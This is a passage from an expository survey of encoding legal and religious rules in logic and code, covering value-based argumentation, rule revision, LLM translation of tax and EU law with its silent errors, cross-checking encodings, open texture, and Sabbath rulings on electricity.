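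The team tested the encoding on two American disputes over animals. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Post was chasing a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. In *Conti v. ASPCA*, a parrot escaped from an animal-protection society and Conti caught it. The team built an argument for each side of the fox case and one for the society in the parrot case.

| Winner | What the argument assumes | Preference |
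|---|---|---|
| Pierson | The fox was wild and roaming free | Stability, which visible possession promotes, outweighs Post's will to have the fox |
| Post | A fox that a professional hunter is pursuing with hounds no longer roams free | Efficiency (fewer foxes raiding farms) together with will outweighs stability |
| The society | Chester was a domestic animal and the society had not stopped caring for him | Responsibility and reliance outweigh stability |

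The proof for Pierson is roughly as follows. Post pursued the fox and therefore intended to have it, so a ruling for him would promote will. Pierson caught the fox and therefore possessed it, so a ruling for him would promote stability. Because someone has appropriated a wild animal, stability for Pierson outweighs will for Post. The court must rule for one of them, so it should rule for Pierson.

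Isabelle's tools proved all three verdicts and confirmed that each set of assumptions was consistent. The courts had decided for Pierson and for the society. But the tools also proved that Post should win, using an argument based on the dissenting judge's opinion.

The exercise did force the team to define "outweighs" exactly. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor (2021), in *Value-Oriented Legal Argumentation in Isabelle/HOL*, compare eight definitions from an existing logic of preference. Under one, every situation with stability is better than every situation where the hunter gets his way. This is too strong, because it ranks a famine with secure property above a good harvest without it. A weaker definition requires only that for every situation where the hunter gets his way, there is a better one with stability. It is one of the few that gave sensible results when the team combined several principles.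 The work also exposed a mistake in the published version of another definition, a kind of error that proof assistants are good at finding.

The 2021 version encodes principles more coarsely than the theory does. It represents each principle as a pair of basic values, which makes stability and efficiency identical because both combine security with utility. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor note this but consider it good enough for their example. However, Post's argument sets efficiency against stability, so in that version only the parties' names would distinguish the two.

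The team also had to prevent a clash between values from making every statement provable. It therefore recorded such clashes with an ordinary predicate, `Conflict`, instead of treating them as logical contradictions. Two clashing values can then both favour Post without causing a contradiction.

None of this determines who should supply the preferences. The preference for Pierson comes from the majority's reasoning in his case, and the one for the society comes from the ruling about Chester. Deriving an outcome from the court's own reasons reconstructs the decision, though Benzmüller and colleagues describe it as prediction. A test of prediction would use preferences from earlier cases to decide later ones that the encoders had not seen.

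Benzmüller and Fuenmayor adopt the view that a lawyer in a hard case builds a theory that yields the result the client wants and tries to show that this theory is better than the opponent's. That works in a courtroom, where an opponent replies and a judge decides. A machine that consults a database has no opponent or judge, so whoever writes the preferences has in effect decided the case in advance. Each preference therefore needs its own source and authority in the database, like any other rule.

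### When a ruling changes

If a higher court overruled *Pierson v. Post*, every verdict that depended on its preference would be in doubt. Stored derivations make it fairly easy to find these verdicts. The program withdraws the rule, follows the links to the conclusions drawn from it, and deletes any conclusion that has no other derivation. For example, if jurists withdrew the rule that permits tayammum for people without water, a traveller whom water would harm could still perform it under the rule about illness.

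When rules are defeasible, withdrawing one can create new conclusions too. If jurists withdrew the exemption for harvests below five loads, a farmer with four loads would owe tax. The program therefore also has to revisit the conclusions that the withdrawn rule had blocked.

An amendment to one heir's share can change the shares of others. Under article 946 in WIPO's version of the Iranian code, a widow inherits from her husband's movable property, buildings and trees, but not from his land. WikiShia, an online encyclopedia of Shi'ism, reports that an amendment changed this article in the wife's favour. Suppose that 96 of the 216 coins in the earlier example represent farmland. Under the old article, the widow receives 15 coins, an eighth of the other 120. If she also inherits from the value of the land, she receives 27. The parents still receive 36 each, so the daughters' part falls from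 129 to 117.

The old rule has to stay in the database because a court may need to divide the estate of someone who died before the amendment, and relatives may want to know why an earlier division came out as it did. Each rule therefore needs the dates when it applied, and each question needs the date of death. Abrogated rulings need similar treatment, since the verses behind them usually remain in the Qur'an and an encoder could otherwise enter the rulings again as current law.

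Sometimes a state changes its law while a religious school keeps its ruling. *Revolutionising Inheritance Laws for the Shia Sect* describes how Pakistan's National Assembly moved in 2019 to give childless Shi'ite widows a quarter of their husbands' entire property, although the traditional rule of the Ja'fari school gives them nothing from land. If the amendment takes effect, it should be entered in a database of Pakistani law but not in one of Ja'fari rulings. An entry labelled only "Shi'ite inheritance" could not record both the state's law and the school's rule.

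An encoder may also have several ways to revise the rules to fit a changed verdict. Suppose a later court awards a hunted fox to the hunter who was chasing it. The encoder could add a rule that close pursuit counts as possession, or a rule that getting rid of foxes outweighs certainty about ownership. Either rule gives the right answer for foxes. But if the next hunter is chasing a harmless deer when a stranger shoots it, the hunter wins under the pursuit rule and may lose under the pest rule. To choose between them, the encoder has to read the court's reasons.

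## Translation by language models and the search for errors

People wrote the encodings described so far, and the work was slow. Fariba Sadri needed two months for 50 pages of the Nationality Act. At that pace, a 5,000-page collection of rulings would take one person almost 17 years. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US tax authority's Direct File software took more than two years and $16 million to build.

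A language model can draft code for a page of law in minutes. Researchers call this automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language "autoformalization".

Asking a model directly for a verdict, without encoding the rules, has worked poorly for tax. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (July 2025) found that leading models correctly calculated fewer than a third of a simplified set of US federal returns. The models misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025) points to a set of tax cases that models struggle with but that a Prolog program solves perfectly once someone has encoded the statutes and the facts.

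A typical pipeline for producing such a program has six stages. Take the library ordinance from earlier, under which a late book costs €1 a day but children pay nothing:

1. A program splits the text into small units, here the general charge and the exception for children.
2. The model proposes predicates, the labels from which it will build rules, such as `late(B)` for a book and `child(P)` for a person.
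3. The model writes a rule for each unit.
4. A compiler checks the grammar of the code and whether its parts fit together. The model gets any error messages and tries again.
5. The developers run the code on cases with known answers. A child whose book is three days late should owe nothing, for example.
6. A lawyer compares the rules with the text.

Much of the interpretation happens when the model proposes predicates. The ordinance does not specify when childhood ends, so a model that defines `child(P)` as anyone under 18 has chosen an age limit before writing any rules.

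### Code that compiles but is wrong

Heydari and Leowald write that GPT-4.1, given a few worked examples, produced syntactically valid Catala code for French tax law 88.8 per cent of the time. This figure does not measure whether the code represents the law correctly. They take it from Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger's *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for generating Catala code from legal text and a framework for judging the code's quality.

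Valid syntax means only that the compiler can read the code. A program that capped the untaxed profit on a home at $25 instead of $250,000 would count as a success on this measure, and so would the Catala code in which most of the law students missed a reversed comparison sign.

Heydari and Leowald consider it established that such translation is feasible, and they write that a separate checking program would verify that the translation is correct. But that program would check only that the parts of the code fit together and that certain stated constraints hold. Later in the article, they accept that the code might still encode the wrong rule, a problem they call the specification gap.

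*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) gives examples of code that ran but was wrong. Wiles asked GPT-4, as it stood in January 2024, to translate four English sentences into a logic of norms written in Wolfram Language. The paper appeared in August 2026, but because the model is older, the results don't show how often current models fail.

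While warming up, the model wrote a rule about driving that called a function named `ValidLicenseQ`, which does not exist. This was a loud error. The code didn't run, so the mistake was cheap to catch. Three of the four translations then contained silent errors:

| Sentence | What the code did |
|---|---|
| People who are not wearing a tie or who are blond ought to leave the room | Told everyone to leave |
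| If a manager is obliged to do something, his secretary is obliged to write it in his agenda | Ignored whether the person was a manager |
| A satellite must be more than 200 km from the International Space Station | Measured the distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude |

The model had written code that tested the rule about ties on four people. Three of them did have to leave, so code that told everyone to leave got three answers right. It gave the wrong result for Alice, who was wearing a tie and was not blond. Wiles missed this error, which was in the first line of the output.

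For one test of the rule about secretaries, the model's comment predicted that Laura would have no duty because Dave was not a manager, but the output just below it gave her the duty. Wiles accepted this as well, and found all three silent errors only while preparing the paper. The satellite code could report a breach when a satellite passed 400 km directly above the station, because the distance between them along the ground would be zero.

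### Tax returns as test cases

The largest of the 2026 experiments uses much better tests. Han and colleagues translated US tax forms and their official instructions, which leave less to interpret than the statutes behind them. A program extracts each box that needs a calculation and creates an empty function for it, and a language model fills in the functions from the instructions.

The result covers 26 federal and state forms in more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. Lean's checker confirms that the code is well formed, but the functions are not formally derived from the wording of the instructions.

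Han and colleagues then ran the code on completed returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, with at most two returns per form. These returns show the correct figure in every box, so the system can find the boxes that come out wrong and ask the model to rewrite only those functions. Finally, the team froze the code and tested it on returns that accountants had written for TaxCalcBench. The table shows the percentage of 2025 returns with every box correct, for five of the seven models:

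| Model | No code, with web search | Code, first attempt | Code after ordinary debugging | Code after box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | Not reported | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6's largest gain came simply from writing code, since its first attempt already scored 95 per cent. Box-by-box repair helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, but ordinary debugging worked better for both Claude models. On tax returns for 2024, GPT-5.5 scored only 35.3 per cent after box-by-box repair, mainly because it got the refund line wrong, which made every return with a refund wrong.

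The scores of 66 and 100 per cent may not be directly comparable. Han and colleagues describe 51 test returns, but the 2025 scores without code are all multiples of 2 per cent and those with code are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit samples of 50 and 40. In one of the repair prompts, the developers also tell the model that the reference program often rounds to whole dollars only for TaxCalcBench returns. This reveals no answers, but they evidently wrote the prompt with one convention of the test set in mind.

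A program can get a perfect score even if part of its code is never tested. A branch is one of the alternative paths through a program, such as the one for married couples. The returns used for repair exercised 44 per cent of the branches and the test returns about 73 per cent, so an error in the remaining 27 per cent or so could not have lowered the score.

One of the generated functions shows how this can happen. It limits the deduction for state and local taxes. For most people the limit is $40,000, shrinks by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, and never falls below $10,000. Suppose a second encoder forgets the $10,000 minimum. For someone who paid $30,000 in these taxes, the two versions give:

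| Income | Deduction with the minimum | Deduction without it |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $550,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| $700,000 | $10,000 | −$20,000 |

If the test returns include only the first two incomes, both versions pass every test. At $700,000, the faulty version adds $20,000 to the person's taxable income.

Heydari and Leowald suggest a check that does not depend on choosing good examples. The developers state a constraint, such as "the tax owed is never negative", and a program called a solver looks for any input that breaks it. A similar constraint on deductions would expose the missing minimum. But if the encoder had typed $1,000 instead of $10,000, the deduction would stay positive and the solver would not detect the error.

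### Comparing independent encodings

A second encoding by someone else would probably have the right minimum, and comparing the two would reveal the typing mistake. Comparison also works when nobody knows the right answer in advance, because it only requires finding cases where the encodings differ.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, illustrate their method with an invented law. A company may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The law then states that the data must be deleted if "(a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has requested erasure", with neither "and" nor "or" between the two. One encoding treats either ground as enough, and the other requires both. If the company has a legal basis, the verdicts are:

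| Period expired | Erasure requested | Either ground is enough | Both grounds are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete |
| Yes | No | Delete | Keep |
| No | Yes | Delete | Keep |

With b for the legal basis, p for the expired period and e for the request, the encodings are:

```
A = b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)
B = b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)
```

The two formulas differ exactly when b is true and only one of p and e is true. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, can find such combinations without checking every row of the truth table. A language model then turns them into stories for a lawyer to judge. In one such story, a hospital's retention period has expired but the patient has not asked for erasure.

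Vernie and Grabmair asked nine models from different companies to encode ten EU provisions as trees of yes-or-no conditions. The models divided the provisions differently, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.6 match the concepts across the trees. They chose it because it gave the most consistent results over repeated runs, but they could not measure whether its matches were correct.

The 90 encodings formed 360 pairs, of which 304 had enough concepts in common for a useful comparison. Only about half of those 304 agreed on every case, and one pair differed on 58,283 distinct patterns of facts. Sharing more concepts did not make a pair much more likely to agree. Among the pairs that shared the fewest concepts, 97 per cent agreed because there was almost nothing to compare, so a high rate of agreement can indicate that the encodings have too little in common for a useful test.

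Some disagreements reflected real uncertainty about the law. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In one generated case, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from people's faces. Four models' encodings prohibit the system and four allow it.

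The disagreement is over whether the police exemption also requires lawfully acquired data. Vernie and Grabmair found a similar dispute between the European Commission's guidelines and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. More testing could not resolve the disagreement, because a test needs a known answer. A vote among the models would have been tied.

### When the models share a mistake

Comparing two encodings cannot reveal an error that both contain. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. A term always counts as not negotiated if the seller drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence it. A seller who claims to have negotiated a standard term must prove it.

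Kimi K2.5's encoding counted a term as not negotiated only if the seller had drafted it in advance and also failed to prove negotiation, while GLM-5.1's encoding required only one of these conditions. Comparing the two exposed this difference, and Vernie and Grabmair judged Kimi's version wrong. But the comparison could not have revealed an error that both encodings shared. Both made drafting in advance part of the definition of "not individually negotiated", when the directive gives it as only one way for a term to qualify.

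Language models learn from much of the same text, so several of them are likely to share a common misreading of a law. In this experiment, all nine models also worked from a single article, without the definitions elsewhere in the law, official guidance or court decisions. If a word in the article has a special meaning defined elsewhere and all nine models take it in its everyday sense, their agreement is not independent evidence for that reading. Human encoders with the same training have this problem too, but it is easier to find a lawyer from another tradition than a model trained on different text.

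Heydari and Leowald mention a system outside law that reached 99 per cent soundness by cross-checking several encodings of the same text. This method works best when the encodings have errors in different places, which is not guaranteed with legal texts.

### Proving that two programs agree

For a stricter comparison, Han and colleagues picked 50 functions at random from Claude Opus 5.5's code and had Claude Code, a programming agent, try to prove in Lean that each gives the same result as the reference version. A successful proof covers every possible input, including those that lead to branches no test reaches.

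The agent proved 43 functions equivalent and found counterexamples for the other seven. Six of these came from mistakes in Opus's code and one from a mistake in the reference version, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions specify $200,000.

One of Opus's mistakes was in its code for Virginia's tax form, which grants an exemption for a spouse aged 65 or over. The code looked up the spouse's date of birth under the label `SpouseDOB`, but the label in the input file was `SpouseDOB:`, with a colon. The program therefore found no date and never counted any spouse as 65 or over. It reported no error, and a lawyer reading the rule would have found that it stated the law correctly.

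A proof of equivalence shows only that two programs agree. If Opus had also written $400,000, the proof would have succeeded and the mistake would have gone unnoticed. The method also needs a trustworthy reference version, which machine translation is meant to save people from writing.

### Translating back and asking experts

Reverse translation compares the code with the source text directly. LegAi generates its English sentences from templates, but a language model can describe any code in plain English. In Han and colleagues' version, one prompt has a model describe each function in a sentence or two without seeing the instructions, and another has a model check whether the description matches them. This could catch the missing $10,000 minimum, because the description would not mention it.

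When a language model describes code in English, it may follow the names in the code instead of what the code does. In Wiles's example about secretaries, the function `isManagerObliged` took a manager's name as input and never used it. A model that relied on the function's name would write "if the manager is obliged to do something, the secretary must write it down", which matches the original sentence, so the error would be easy to overlook. The missing colon in the Virginia form would be just as easy to overlook, since an English description would naturally refer to "the spouse's date of birth".

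Experts can compare the code with what the law means, including parts of the law that the model never used. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (January 2026) reports such a review for Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data.

The team used one fixed prompt to instruct a customised ChatGPT-5 to collect related articles and recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), combine them into a detailed rule, restate that rule as if-then rules, and write these in Prolog. The team planned to convert the Prolog into PROLEG, a related language with built-in support for exceptions and the burden of proof. Legal experts reviewed the if-then rules, and PROLEG specialists reviewed the code.

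The lawyers found several mistakes that no compiler would catch:

- **Consent.** The model wrote that consent is not freely given if a company makes it a condition of a contract that does not require it. Under the GDPR this is a factor to weigh, along with others, so it does not settle the question alone.
- **Contracts.** An organisation may process data before a contract exists if the steps are necessary and the person has asked for them. One of the model's sub-rules left out the request.
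- **Legal duties.** The model added the phrase "without an EU legal mandate", which does not appear in the relevant text.
- **General principles.** The model made compliance with the principles in Article 5 a condition of the rule on contracts. It did not do so consistently for the other grounds, although the principles apply to all processing.

The mistake about consent would be hard to repair with a plain Horn rule, which either produces its conclusion or does not. An encoder cannot use such a rule to record that a condition "counts against" consent without also deciding how much it counts.

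Expert reviewers can also be wrong, and in one case the model's reading may well be better than theirs. They objected that the model had limited "vital interests", another of the grounds in Article 6, to interests essential for life or physical integrity. They thought the term could also cover private property. But Recital 46 of the GDPR describes this ground as protecting "an interest which is essential for the life" of a person, and the prompt included an instruction to use the recitals.

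The review covered one article and gives no error rate, so it shows the kinds of mistakes to look for but not how common they are. Repeating the same prompt sometimes produced a slightly different set of related articles. Vernie and Grabmair cite another 2026 project on the GDPR, in which Nguyen and colleagues traced most failures to the choice of concepts rather than to faulty logic. This fits the PROLEG team's findings and suggests that reviewers should check the predicates most carefully.

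Reading thousands of rules is also slow, and reviewers get tired. Vernie and Grabmair's stories may help, because a lawyer can decide without reading a formula whether the hospital may keep its records. But Vernie and Grabmair warn that the model writing the story may misdescribe the case, and that a correct verdict on one case is only weak evidence that the rest of the encoding is correct.

### Religious texts

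The experiments described here used tax law, EU law and short English sentences. None of them tested a model on encoding a religious ruling, so their success rates cannot be assumed to hold for fiqh or halakha.

Inheritance law would be the most natural place to start because it resembles tax. The answers are numbers, and many manuals work through examples step by step, so developers could repair a program share by share, much as Han and colleagues did box by box. But some estates, unlike the test returns, have several correct answers. The widow in the earlier example receives 24 gold coins under Sunni law and 27 under Ja'fari law. If the models had read far more Sunni texts than Ja'fari ones, all nine might award her 24, and comparing their answers would reveal no discrepancy. The developers would therefore need separate tests for each school.

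A model would also have to give a checkable derivation of each rule from its source, which these experiments did not ask for. To encode the verse about freeing a slave after zihar, it would have to state whether the word "believing" carries over from the other verse. If it adopted one school's answer without stating that choice, the code would still run and pass every test from that school.

Published fatwas and responsa could serve as test cases for other subjects. A few would not be enough, since even the faulty tayammum rule gave the right answer for the one user in its example. The developers would also need rulings from outside the model's training data, and those may be hard to find among texts that people have copied and quoted for centuries.

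## Matching the facts of a case to the database

Even a correct rule can't be applied until someone states the facts of the case in the rule's own vocabulary. In the tayammum example, the ill man writes that he has no water, and Abdelwahab's program turns this into `unavailable(water)`. But he could truthfully write that even if there were a well behind the next house. *Reliance of the Traveller* expects someone who thinks there may be water nearby to search his belongings and ask his companions before using earth instead. Someone has to judge whether he looked hard enough, and the database contains no derivation for that. The same is true of deciding whether taking a bicycle was "theft" or pressing a switch was "work".

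### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. Everyone can recognise a cat, he observed, but people have no rule for whether it would still be a cat if it grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, because they have never needed one. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. People can make a vague word more precise by adding a rule, but no definition covers every possible surprise.

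The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars fall within the rule's "core of settled meaning". Bicycles and toy cars fall in a "penumbra of doubt", where Hart thought judges had to use discretion. Heydari and Leowald also place a war-memorial tank in the penumbra, an example that goes back to Hart's critic Lon Fuller, who imagined local patriots mounting an army truck on a pedestal in the park. The example is difficult for Hart because a truck is clearly a vehicle, and the doubt comes from the purpose of the ban. A program that checked only whether the truck is a vehicle would find that the memorial breaks the rule.

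At least three different difficulties can stop a program from matching a case to a rule, and they need different treatment.

Vague words have no sharp boundaries. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the classic puzzle: if ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain never makes a difference, then a single grain should be a heap too. "Too far from water" raises the same puzzle, with steps in place of grains. Hanafi jurists settle it by treating water a mile away as unavailable. This cut-off is a little arbitrary, but a program can apply it, and the database entry can record it as an interpretive premise.

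Evaluative words are harder. The UK Highway Code tells drivers to be considerate to other road users. In a talk summarised by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, Louise Dennis, who formalised the Code with two colleagues, gives this as an example of a rule that relies on unwritten social norms. Two people can watch a video of a car overtaking a cyclist, agree on every speed and distance, and still disagree about whether the driver was considerate. *Metis AI* (2026) connects such norms with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as fairness, whose correct application people permanently and legitimately dispute. For questions like these, Heydari and Leowald would have a checker confirm that an argument addresses every required factor and that its deductive steps are valid, but not that its premises are right. A judgment that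 weighed privacy against free speech would pass if it discussed both and reasoned validly, even if it badly misjudged their relative importance.

Unforeseen cases can arise even when a rule's words are neither vague nor evaluative. A council that banned vehicles in 1950 made no decision about electric scooters. Kendrick (2023) distinguishes learning about a thing from learning how people use a word, using the example of a dish called a "smörgastrata". Being told that a smörgastrata is a sandwich teaches you about the dish if you asked what it is, but about the local use of "sandwich" if you asked what people around here consider one. A camera can measure how fast a scooter goes, but a better camera won't show whether the town counts it as a vehicle.

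### Electricity on the Sabbath

Exodus 35:3 forbids lighting a fire on the Sabbath, and the Mishnah lists 39 categories of forbidden work, including kindling, cooking and building. When electric appliances appeared, rabbis had to decide whether using a switch fell under any of them. Orthodox authorities gave several answers:

| Category | Reasoning | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kindling | A glowing metal filament counts as fire | Filament bulbs and heaters, but not a fan or an LED lamp |
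| Building (Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz) | Closing a circuit joins the parts of a device into a working whole | Anything with a switch |
| Creating something new (Rabbi Yitzchak Schmelkes) | Starting a current resembles putting scent into a garment, which the Talmud forbids | Anything with a switch |
| None, only custom (Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach) | Closing a circuit is more like closing a door than building a house, and the ban on scenting clothes does not extend to currents | Devices that give neither light nor heat |

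Auerbach still told people not to use such devices, because observant Jews had generally accepted the ban. So all these rabbis would forbid switching on a fan, and a database that stored only the verdict would show no disagreement. But the reasons affect which exceptions apply. The Torah itself forbids building, while only rabbinic law forbids creating something new, and rabbinic bans allow more exceptions, for example for someone who is ill but not in danger. Other rabbis disagree about the verdict too. In 1950 the law committee of the American Conservative movement accepted a responsum that permitted electric lights.

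Test cases about filament bulbs could not distinguish "kindling" from "building", because both prohibitions cover the bulb. The difference would appear only when somebody asked about an LED lamp.

### What happens to a closed chapter

The Mishnah's list of 39 categories stayed closed throughout this debate, while rabbis argued about where a switch belonged on it. The same problem can arise with Abdelwahab's closed chapters, which assume that jurists have listed every relevant concept in advance. Even if a database has a ruling for every category, including "kindling" and "building", someone must still decide which category a fan belongs to before the database can give an answer about it.

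Jurists could use narrower concepts that almost anyone can apply, such as "a metal filament glows", but a list of such concepts would soon become incomplete. One written in 1900 would have had no column for an LED. Broad concepts can cover new inventions but require judgement to apply, and I don't see a way to avoid both problems.

Abdelwahab's system might detect some gaps. It builds its grammar from the rules and accepts a question only if the question contains something matching every condition of at least one rule. It might therefore fail to parse a question about something outside the chapter, which would at least warn the user. But users who want an answer will probably reword the question until the program accepts it, and they may leave out a detail that matters to the ruling.

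*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) acknowledges that the LogiKEy method does not eliminate open texture. The method lets experts try out different definitions of a vague concept and see what follows from each.

### Arabic without its vowels

Abdelwahab's parser adds a more mundane difficulty. It needs classical Arabic with every short vowel marked, while people normally write Arabic without most of these marks. The final vowel often shows a noun's case, and the case shows who did what to whom:

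- *aqraḍa al-tājiru al-muʿallima*: the merchant lent money to the teacher
- *aqraḍa al-tājira al-muʿallimu*: the teacher lent money to the merchant

The two sentences are identical in everyday spelling. A reader would normally assume the first meaning, because the subject usually comes before the object, and would check it against the context.

The parser instead compares each noun's case with the open slots in its grammar. The nominative typically marks the person who acts, and the accusative the person or thing acted on. Abdelwahab proposes running the text through a program that adds the missing vowels before parsing, but acknowledges that if this program adds the wrong ending, the parser will accept the wrong legal role and may produce an incorrect fatwa. In the example above, the wrong person would owe the money. Abdelwahab leaves error recovery to future work.

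He also proves that the grammar gives each sentence only one reading, but this depends on the vowel marks. Ordinary text needs a program to add them, and the ambiguity remains in that step. Even with correct endings, the parser sometimes needs the rest of the sentence. In the tayammum question, "water" and "earth" are both nominative, so their endings don't show which of them the man lacks.

Someone must also list the different ways of expressing each concept. One of Abdelwahab's examples is the start of a prayer time, which people may describe by mentioning the call to prayer. But some mosques give an extra call before the time for the dawn prayer begins. If the list treated any call as the start of the prayer time, the program would let a worshipper there pray too early.

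### How small errors add up

Abdelwahab's sample rule for tayammum has five conditions. Suppose a program classifies each of them correctly 95 per cent of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

In about 23 cases out of 100, at least one fact is wrong. A proof checker would catch none of these errors, because it takes the facts as given. To get all five conditions right in 95 per cent of cases, the program would need to be about 99 per cent accurate on each.

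The errors may not be independent. All five facts would be right in anywhere from 75 per cent of cases, if no two errors ever occurred together, to 95 per cent, if they always did.

A wrong fact does not always change the verdict. If this rule is the only route to permission, and the errors are independent, the chances are:

| True situation | Possible wrong verdict | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All five conditions hold | No permission | 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% |
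| Exactly one condition fails | Permission | 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 4% |
| Exactly two conditions fail | Permission | 0.05² × 0.95³ ≈ 0.2% |

The rule mostly fails by not applying when it should. This may be tolerable for a permission, since the man can ask a scholar instead. But if a prohibition had five conditions, the program would miss about 23 per cent of the acts it should forbid.

### Leaving the classification to a person or a language model

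The Nationality Act program prompted its user to say whether vague terms applied. Guillaume Aucher and colleagues have built a similar prototype with the Cour de cassation, one of France's highest courts, for disputes over trade-union elections. According to Ciabattoni and colleagues, the judge answers true-or-false questions, some in a required order, and the program derives a recommendation from the answers. The judge remains responsible for each classification, and a later reader can see which answer led to the result.

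Judges also disagree, even about words that look technical. *The open texture of 'algorithm' in legal language* (Baldini and De Benedetto, 2024) analyses a case in which the trial court and the appeal court interpreted "algorithm" differently. The database should therefore record both how the facts were classified and who classified them.

A language model could handle the easy classifications and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, propose using models to find the open-textured terms in a regulation. That could show developers which conditions are likely to need a person, although finding the word "reasonable" in a text is much easier than deciding whether someone acted reasonably. Models misjudged eligibility in the tax experiment by Bock and colleagues, which is some evidence that they struggle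 with such decisions, but the experiment used models from 2025 and may understate what current ones can do.

Abstaining can also leave many cases undecided, because each case needs an answer on every condition. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 80 per cent of questions about single conditions, gets 99 per cent of those answers right, and abstains on the rest. If the conditions are independent, it will answer all five in only 33 per cent of cases (0.8⁵). All five answers will be right in about 95 per cent of those cases, but a person will still need to decide the remaining two-thirds of all cases.

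The database must also keep "undecided" separate from "false". For example, a rule might require you to return weapons a friend lent you unless he has gone mad. If he has gone mad but the model abstains on his sanity, a Prolog program cannot prove the exception, so it treats him as sane and concludes that you must return the weapons.

A model will not abstain when it is confidently wrong. For example, *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) mentions that bees are sometimes legally fish. California's wildlife code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, and in 2022 a court held that this let the state protect bumblebees as an endangered species. A model that relied on the everyday meaning of "fish" would confidently conclude that bumblebees are not fish.

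### Refining a category case by case

Courts often define a category case by case. The philosopher John Horty has turned this practice into a formal "reason model", building on a proposal by Grant Lamond. Each decided case records the factors that were present, the outcome, and the reason for the outcome, which is a set of factors favouring the winning side. In deciding the case, the court ranks that reason, and any larger set on the same side that includes it, above every opposing reason present in the case. A later court may reach any decision that does not contradict the rankings so far.

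Heydari and Leowald apply the model to the park. A court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because it is motor-powered and fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. Danger therefore outranks recreation, with these results:

| New case | Reason to ban it | Reason to allow it | What the court may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorised scooter | Danger | Recreation | It must ban the scooter |
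| Child's tricycle | None | Recreation | It must allow the tricycle |
| Ambulance | Danger | Emergency use | It may decide either way |

If the court allows the ambulance, emergency use will outrank danger in later cases. Heydari and Leowald infer that open texture shrinks as precedents accumulate. This would follow if the list of reasons were fixed, but new inventions bring new reasons. None of these rankings would decide the case of a delivery robot that moves at walking pace but blocks the path for wheelchairs.

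The ambulance also shows a risk in using one label for several purposes. Everyone agrees that an ambulance is a vehicle, and the question is whether it should be exempt from the ban. If the database recorded the court's decision as "an ambulance is not a vehicle", the ambulance would also be exempt from any rule that requires vehicles to have working brakes.

Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008) proposed using precedents to interpret unclear terms in ethical rules. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, discusses a possible application of the reason model to a robot childminder. The robot's norms could be built up from decisions about particular situations, so nobody would have to write all the rules in advance.

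Canavotto and Horty give a household example in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. Emma folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she threw toys on the floor and was inattentive in class. Her mother, Jo, decides that Emma tidied her room and so behaved well at home, but that she misbehaved at school. Jo decides that behaviour at home matters more, so Emma may have ice cream. Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks his father, Jack, for ice cream.

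If Jack looks only at the basic facts, he is free to refuse, because Jo did not compare making a bed with interrupting a teacher. But if he also has to respect the intermediate categories, he must say yes, because Max, like Emma, behaved well at home and misbehaved at school.

Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, objects that such intermediate categories often come from the engineers who built the model and have no legal standing. He also argues that different facts can support the same category with different strength. If Max had set fire to a wastepaper basket, that would also be "misbehaving at school", but Jack would have good reason to treat it differently. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) replies on behalf of a related model, which is meant to avoid the wrong outcomes in Bench-Capon's examples. The dispute matters for a database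 of rulings because "theft", "work" and "vehicle" are such intermediate categories, although they do have legal standing.

Precedents also help only if later decision-makers accept them. Jack and Jo have agreed to follow each other's decisions, but Karelitz and Auerbach had no such agreement about electric circuits. Jewish rulings would need a separate set of precedents for each authority.

Even then, the model has to start from basic factors, which Canavotto and Horty define as concepts whose application nobody disputes. That assumption is reasonable for two parents standing in Emma's bedroom, but a robot childminder would have to decide from a camera image whether the pile on her chair counts as folded clothes.

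## Using the database to guide a machine's decisions

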